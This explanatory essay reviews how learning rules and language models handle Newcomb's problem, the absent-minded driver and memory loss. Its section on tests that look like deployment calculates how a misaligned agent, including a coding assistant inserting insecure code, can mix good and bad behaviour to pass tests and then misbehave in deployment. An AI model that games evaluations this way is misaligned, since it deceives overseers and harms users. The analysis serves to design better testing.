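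Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy is stable against such joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. Mutual cooperation on summed rewards is therefore stable, but the taxis' coin toss is not. They also generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were random, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the number of players and actions. In games built so that the best outcome has everyone doing the same thing, it was always stable.

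### Newcomb's problem with a simulated run

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually get the $1,000,000.

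Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The copy one-boxes with probability q₁ and the real agent with probability q₂, on separate draws, so the expected payoff is

1,000,000q₁ + 1,000(1 − q₂).

The simulated and real runs use the same policy. If training credits the decisions in both runs with the payoff, the slope with respect to the probability of taking one box is 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000, and the agent learns to take one box. If training leaves out the simulated run, the slope is −1,000 and the agent learns to take both boxes.

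It would learn the second lesson slowly. With a fair coin and the average payoff as a baseline, each episode's estimate of the slope is about +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. After a million episodes, the typical error in the average would still be about 1,000, which is as large as the slope.

Cooper and colleagues' reason for CDT to take one box corresponds to crediting both runs. An agent that might be the simulation might cause the predictor to fill the box by taking one box. If the agent gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real agent, one-boxing has a higher expected payoff by ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500. Each episode has two decisions, which gives the slope of 2 × 499,500 = 999,000.

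The argument also works for less accurate predictors. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, which makes it right 75% of the time. The agent makes one decision if there is no simulation and two if there is, so its thirder credence in being simulated is 1/3. One-boxing is then better by about $332,667 per decision. The agent makes 1.5 decisions on average, so the total expected advantage is $499,000, which equals the difference between the expected payoffs of a committed one-boxer ($750,000) and a committed two-boxer ($251,000).

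Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends to predictors that don't literally simulate anyone. They start from the function that links the agent's probability of an action to the probability that another part of the world responds in a given way. In one example, a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³ if the agent cooperates with probability q. The twin behaves as though it ran three simulations of the agent, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. The twin makes two such decisions, so there are six simulations in all, and the agent gives only 1/7 credence to being itself rather than one of the simulations.

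Only functions that are a particular kind of polynomial can be translated exactly into simulations, but a series of simulation models can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. If the function has a well-defined slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues can also assign the credences without a simulation model. CDT then permits the ex ante optimal plan, though it may permit other plans too.

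No reasonable assignment of credences works for every discontinuous function of the policy. For example, suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy and fills a box if the agent's probability q of taking only that box is at least 1/2. The best policy is q = 1/2, which earns $1,000,500 on average. On both sides of that point, the expected payoff has a slope of −1,000 in q, so a policy-gradient learner that starts above 1/2 lowers q past the threshold and ends up taking both boxes for $1,000. The approach also requires each simulated or real decision to be drawn independently.

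Philosophers still disagree about what Newcomb's problem shows. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version, and that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by accurately simulating the participant's thoughts, which is currently far-fetched. It recommends two-boxing against the good but imperfect predictors that could exist now. However, anyone who has a computer program's code and parameters can simulate it by running a copy.

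### Predicting the action itself

A learner can take one box without any credit for a simulation if the prediction tracks the action it actually takes. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested SARSA in a version of Newcomb's problem in which an underwater robot decides whether to repair a leak. If it repairs, it loses 2,000 if the prediction is that its partner will also repair, and 4,000 otherwise. If it doesn't repair, it loses 1,000 less in each case.

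The prediction matches the robot's action with a fixed probability m. Repairing costs 4,000 − 2,000m on average and not repairing costs 1,000 + 2,000m, so repairing is better when m is above 0.75. Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps each, SARSA learned to repair when m was high and not to repair when m was low, and it chose almost at random when m was near 0.75.

SARSA reaches the evidential answer here because its average reward after each action includes the effect of the prediction matching that action. But this is an ordinary learning problem, in which rewards depend only on the action. In the prisoner's dilemma form of the task, the partner's behaviour did not depend on the robot's action. SARSA learned not to repair when each robot received only its own costs, and to repair when each received the sum of both robots' costs.

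### When rewards depend on the policy

Suppose the environment responds to the agent's action probabilities, and the learner sees only its actions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) calls this a Newcomblike decision process. It is like an ordinary MDP, except that rewards and transitions can also depend directly on the policy.

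The motivating example is a self-driving car. If a car experimented by choosing between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving might do better. But once people learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, and careful trips would then take longer than the experiment suggested.

Bell and colleagues study learners that assign values to actions, such as Q-learning and SARSA. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest value available, given how the environment responds to that policy. They prove that if a learner's policy converges, the final policy is strongly ratifiable, provided that the learner's choices become greedy in the limit and its values become accurate if its policy settles. If another action were better under the final policy, the learner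 would eventually discover this and switch to it. Q-learning and SARSA with a lookup table meet the second condition if they keep exploring, their step sizes shrink suitably, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor has filled the opaque box and 0 if not, while two-boxing pays 15 if the box is full and 5 if not. The probability that the box is full equals q, the agent's probability of one-boxing. The policy's expected reward is therefore 5 + 5q, so the best policy is to one-box every time. But two-boxing pays 5 more under any fixed policy, so it is the only strongly ratifiable choice. If the learner converges, it two-boxes and gets 5 instead of the 10 it would get by one-boxing.

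The slope of the expected reward shows what these learners leave out. With two actions, and q as the probability of the first, it is

[R₁(q) − R₂(q)] + [qR₁′(q) + (1 − q)R₂′(q)],

where R₁(q) and R₂(q) are the actions' expected rewards and R₁′(q) and R₂′(q) are their slopes. A table of action values captures the first bracket, which compares the actions while holding the environment's response fixed. It omits the second, which measures how the response changes with the policy.

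| Problem | Effect the learner credits | Effect it omits | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, own rewards | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Newcomb's problem, simulated run left out | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | +999,000 |
| Newcomb's problem in Bell and colleagues | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Death in Damascus | 10 − 20q | 10 − 20q | 20 − 40q |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | 10 − 15q | 10 − 15q | 20 − 30q |

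In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and earns 10 by avoiding Death, who chooses a city by predicting the traveller's policy. In the asymmetric version, the traveller still earns 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo. If he chooses Aleppo with probability q, his expected payoff is 20q − 15q². This is exactly five times the driver's 4p − 3p², so the best policy again has a probability of 2/3. In both versions, the omitted effect happens to equal the credited one, so leaving it out doesn't move the point where the slope is zero, and the best policy is ratifiable.

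Several policies can be ratifiable at once. Suppose the agent plays a game against someone who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. A learner that starts out mostly choosing b may keep choosing b and earn half of what it could.

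If the learner stops exploring, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still uses have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. So a learner could keep one-boxing if it stopped exploring before learning that two-boxing pays more.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but learners can't always reach it. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades never settles on choosing each city half the time. It almost always goes to the city it currently prefers, and Death is almost always waiting there. It earns close to 0, while choosing by coin toss would earn 5 on average.

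Softmax learners can do better. In the asymmetric version, Bell and colleagues lowered the temperature at different rates and ran at least 20,000 trials at each rate. The learner reliably reached the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they constructed a three-action problem in which softmax fails. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and whenever the learner gets close to it, the learned values shift the policy away again. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges.

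Another example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which earns ⅓ × 1 − ⅓ × 10 = −3 on average. This is the worst possible policy. Always playing rock would earn 0, because the opponent would always play rock too, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat that opponent. In simulations, softmax learners kept changing their policies, and an ε-greedy learner cycled between the moves in longer and longer phases. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges, but have not proved it.

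Even if the policy keeps switching, the share of time spent on each action may settle. For problems with one state and fading exploration, Bell and colleagues prove that every action with a lasting share must earn the same reward if the agent always takes it. In the asymmetric problem, always going to Damascus earns 0 and always going to Aleppo earns 5, so the learner can't settle on a split between them. Under their further conditions, it can only settle on going to Aleppo almost always. An exploratory trip to Damascus earns 10 because Death is waiting in Aleppo. If the learner then starts to prefer Damascus, its next trip there earns about 0 and it goes back to Aleppo. It earns about 5 per trip, although the best mix would earn 6.67.

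### A dilemma with one's later self

The other player can also be the same agent one step later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. The agent can't see its previous action. They set the discount factor to zero so that the agent would count only its immediate reward. Such an agent has no incentive to change its environment for future benefit, so they wanted it to defect.

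REINFORCE defected as intended, but Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, typically on 80% to 90% of steps. Under any fixed policy, defecting would appear to earn ½ more than cooperating, because the previous action would be unrelated to the current one. But the policy changed during learning, and whichever action it favored at the time usually followed the same action. Cooperating therefore usually earned 0 in periods when the policy favored cooperation, and defecting usually earned −½ in periods when it favored defection. The version of the policy was a hidden common cause of the previous and current actions, as in the replay buffer that mixed two drivers.

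In the runs where the agent cooperated, both action values stayed near −0.07. In the others, the value of cooperating fell to about −0.92 and the value of defecting to about −0.45. Cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, but it required the agent to start just after a cooperative action, with one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

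Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to REINFORCE. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner's score depends partly on what it did one step earlier, so selection can reward cooperation even though each learner's own learning rule gives no weight to future rewards. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

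To prevent it, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperated, another received the benefit. The Q-learners then mostly defected in every run. Cooperation under population-based training fell to near its original level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. The rotation did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted users' interests faster and further.

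### Learning about whole policies

A learner can avoid the omitted term by comparing whole policies, as the driver does when he holds one choice for a whole trip. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent of this kind in Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to uncertainty that scores each policy by its worst expected result over a set of possible models. The opaque box held 10 or nothing, the transparent box held 1, and the predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5, a random guess, to 1. The expected payoff of one-boxing with probability q was

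10[(2α − 1)q + 1 − α] + (1 − q).

Its slope is 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that point and earned the best possible payoff both above and below it. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The problem was also fully specified, so the worst-case rule had no uncertainty to act on. The result is evidence for scoring whole policies, but any method that maximised the same formula would have made the same choice.

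Learning such scores from experience is harder. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes the environment. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, and it corresponds to a ratifiable policy. An optimal policy has the highest return once its effect on the environment is included. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods were designed to find only stable policies. They repeatedly retrained the agent while treating the current environment as fixed, so they left out the policy's effect on the environment, as a table of action values does.

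An agent could also learn to predict its own actions along with everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyses idealised agents that form beliefs about a whole universe, including themselves. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it knows it is playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects a reward of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates even though it values only its own reward.

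Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each one does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof assumes that each agent starts with some credence in the true description of the universe. Language models also learn to predict actions and observations during pretraining. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning that follows usually treats the pretrained model only as a starting policy and doesn't use its predictions to choose actions.

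## What do they predict when an agent loses its memory?

The prediction depends on whether the agent was already losing its memory during training. If it was, its updates averaged over the situations it could no longer tell apart, and it converges to the same policy as the absent-minded driver. If it starts forgetting only after training, its updates never averaged over those situations, so it does whatever it learned to do in the training situation that its current observation resembles.

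### Forgetting during training

Developers can have good reasons to make an agent forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a major error. It has to judge how good the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about that person. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and make one such error a year, while the other half make ten. Then one takeover in 11 involves a careful driver. An assistant that learns equally from every takeover gives "careful driver" a weight of 1/11, as a thirder would. That is the right weight, rather than 1/2, for deciding how to act at a takeover.

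If the absent-minded driver forgets the first exit on every training trip, the learning rules lead to these results:

| Learning rule | Probability of continuing | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo values, with gradual policy changes | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| REINFORCE | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline, divided by episode length | 0.869 | 1.211 |
| First-visit Monte Carlo | 1 | 1 |
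| One-step SARSA, with gradual policy changes | 0.333 | 1 |
| Q-learning with a little random exploration | Keeps switching | About 1 |

### Forgetting only after training

Now suppose the driver trains with a working memory. At the first exit his history is empty, and at the second it contains one exit. He learns to continue at the first and leave at the second, which earns 4 on every trip. Since no two states look alike, all the algorithms in the table can learn this policy.

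After training, the driver loses his history just before the second exit. In training, an empty history always meant the first exit, where continuing led to a payoff of 4 and leaving to 0. So he continues, ends up at the motel and earns 1. If he had known in the bar that he would forget, he could have planned to continue with probability 2/3 and earned 4/3 on average.

The driver's implicit credence still comes from his training data. Every update for an empty history came from the first exit, so that exit has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Once the wipes begin, half of the exits he meets with an empty history are second exits, but his learned values don't change unless training continues.

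This mistake matters only if his memory fails often. Let w be the probability that he forgets the first exit, and p the probability that he continues when his history is empty. If he remembers, he leaves at the second exit and earns 4. His expected payoff is

p[4(1 − w) + w(4 − 3p)] = 4p − 3wp².

The best p is 2/(3w), or 1 if that is larger than 1. So if he forgets on at most two-thirds of trips, the best plan is still to continue whenever his history is empty, as he learned to do. With w = 0.1, he earns 3.7 per trip. One in 11 of his empty histories then comes from the second exit, so he acts correctly despite having the wrong implicit credence. With w = 0.9, he earns 1.3 per trip, while the best plan would earn about 1.48.

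Further training can correct his policy, but it may start slowly. Suppose he now forgets on every trip, and REINFORCE adjusts a parameter θ with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of his expected payoff with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(4 − 6p).

If earlier training left the driver at p = 0.999, the slope is about −0.002, compared with 0.25 for a driver who starts at p = 0.5. He rarely leaves when his history is empty, so he gets little evidence that leaving would sometimes take him home.

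Wiping an agent's memory also does less damage if the agent never learned to use its history. Gözel's agents gained little from their past observations, so removing those observations might change little.

Language-model agents raise the same issue when a developer clears, shortens or summarises their context, the text they can currently read. Suppose an agent has to send an invoice once, and loses its context just after sending it. If an empty context always meant a new task in training, the agent may send the invoice again. If training included such resets, it could have learned to check its sent messages first. A summary of the lost context would also prevent the duplicate if it recorded that the invoice had been sent. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which algorithm trained it and which situations produced a similar context during training.

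### Tests that look like deployment

Sometimes a developer wants an agent to be unable to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. If the two look exactly alike and the agent doesn't remember earlier tests, it can't behave well only in tests. The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues includes simulation problems of this kind.

In a simple example, a tester examines a misaligned agent, one that prefers an action the tester considers bad. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5. If the agent acts badly in the test, the episode ends and the agent earns 0. If it acts well, the tester runs a second test with probability 4/5. An agent that fails no test goes into deployment, where it earns 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. The agent cannot tell these decisions apart.

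Let g be the probability that the agent acts well. Its expected payoff is

(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) × (10 − 9g).

The first bracket is its chance of reaching deployment, and the second is its average payoff there. The best g is about 0.55, which earns 2.43. Always acting well earns 1, and always acting badly earns 2, because the tester skips testing a fifth of the time.

More testing makes good behaviour more worthwhile. If the tester always runs N tests, the expected payoff is gᴺ(10 − 9g). The table shows the agent's best plan under different amounts of testing.

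| Tests | Best chance of acting well | Chance of deployment | Chance of deployment and acting badly there | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| At most one, with probability 4/5 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 3.33 |
| At most two, each with probability 4/5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 2.43 |
| Exactly two | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Exactly five | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Exactly nine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

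*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two benefits of such tests. Screening means catching a misaligned agent before deployment, and disciplining means making it behave better once deployed. When nine tests are certain to take place, the benefit is entirely disciplinary. The agent passes every test, so the tester never learns that it is misaligned, but it does no harm as long as it can't tell deployment from a test. Chen and colleagues find that screening still works if the agent gets partial clues about whether a task is real.

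Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply the same reasoning to a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. The developer runs N tests and deploys the assistant only if it passes them all. Each piece of insecure code in deployment is worth 1 to a misaligned assistant, and each piece of secure code is worth u. Its best probability of writing insecure code is

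1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)],

or 0 if that is negative. With 1,000 tests and u = 0, the probability is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities over 10,000 uses. The result is very sensitive to u. If secure code is worth even slightly more than 1/1,001 to the assistant, its best plan is never to write insecure code, because deployment is then too valuable to risk.

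These calculations assume that the agent has found its best plan, which not every learning rule would find. In the example with at most two tests, REINFORCE would reach g = 0.55 from most starting points if training included the tests. If g started below about 0.02, however, the agent would learn to act badly every time. At g = 0.55, about 30% of the agent's decisions are in deployment, so its thirder credence in being in deployment is also about 30%. Under CDT with this credence, both actions have a value of about 2.96.

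One-step SARSA would lead the agent to act badly every time. The learned value of acting badly is at least 2 whatever the agent's policy. If acting well had the same value, passing a test would seem to gain the agent nothing, because it brings the agent back to the same observation. Acting well would then be worth only 1, its reward in deployment. So the two actions never have equal values, and acting badly always looks better.

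An agent that trained only in deployment and first faced tests afterwards would also act badly every time. The tests would screen it well, catching it in four episodes out of five, but they would not deter it from acting badly, because its training never linked good behaviour to reaching deployment.

Larger versions of the benchmark problem have several kinds of test and several rounds of deployment. A self-driving car, for instance, might face tests in a city, on a highway and in bad weather. The agent might behave well in one setting so that it can misbehave in another.

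### What language models say about where they are

We can also ask language models about self-location directly. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven models for their "personal answers" to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem, and for their confidence in each. Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max all gave the thirder's answer and took one box. The test did not sample each model many times, and small changes in wording affected the confidence figures.

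The AI company Opper used a version closer to a language model's real situation. Someone flips a coin and asks the model a question once after tails or twice after heads, and the model doesn't remember being asked before. When asked how likely tails was, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Sleeping Beauty "in disguise" and answered 1/3, treating the three possible occasions of being asked as equally likely.

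The models' answers about decisions are harder to match to a single rule. The early-2026 test also reduced the large prize in Newcomb's problem from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still took one. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that one box was worth about $990 on average and two boxes about $1,010, yet Grok chose one box. Both CDT and EDT recommend taking two boxes on those figures, so Grok's choice did not follow from its calculation. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), jacktlab also found that the models agreed on taking one box in the original problem, and warned that a model's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones.

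DTBench is a more systematic test, with 537 multiple-choice questions about problems in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on these. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box.

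These tests measure how models reason about such problems and which answers they endorse, but none of them places a model at the driver's exits and counts how often it continues. That would help show which decision theory the model follows, because a model that combined its thirder answer with EDT would continue with probability 0.53, while one that combined it with CDT could settle on the best plan, which is to continue with probability 0.67.

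### Why a stated credence can differ from the training weights

A language model can give the thirder's answer even if its training never gave look-alike situations the thirder's weights. Its pretraining text may include arguments about Sleeping Beauty and solutions to the driver's problem. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, for example, uses the standard payoffs and derives the answer of 2/3. We could test whether a model can solve the problem without recalling a solution by changing the payoffs. If getting home were worth 6, the best probability of continuing would be 0.6.

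A stated credence can also change during a conversation, when no training takes place and the averages computed in training stay the same. In the early-2026 test, Claude sometimes switched to the double-halfer's answer after reading a series of posts that defended it and going through the argument step by step. It reported 55% confidence in its new answer.

A model might state the right credence and still act as it was trained to. Suppose a language model learned to drive with a working memory and then began to lose its history at the second exit. It could correctly explain that an empty history no longer tells it which exit it has reached, and still continue out of habit. If it reasoned about the memory loss before each choice, its stated credence might influence what it did. The training weights alone are therefore not enough to predict the behaviour of an agent that can reason about its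 own situation.

Training can still shift the theory a model endorses. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The training program sampled 16 responses to each prompt and graded each response by its average score against the other 15. Within each group of 16, defecting always scored about 1.13 points more than cooperating, so the updates favoured reasoning that led to defection.

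After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a procedure that its copies and predictors also run.

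The change in Kimi's answers depended on the wording of the question. Before training, none of its answers called it irrational to cooperate with a copy, but after training, 18 of 20 did. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users often favour cooperating with a copy, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma. Kimi's answer was always no, both before and after training.

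The experiment measured attitudes to decision theories, not credences about location. To test those credences, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same memoryless task, giving every decision equal weight in one copy's training and every episode equal weight in the other's, and then ask both about Sleeping Beauty.
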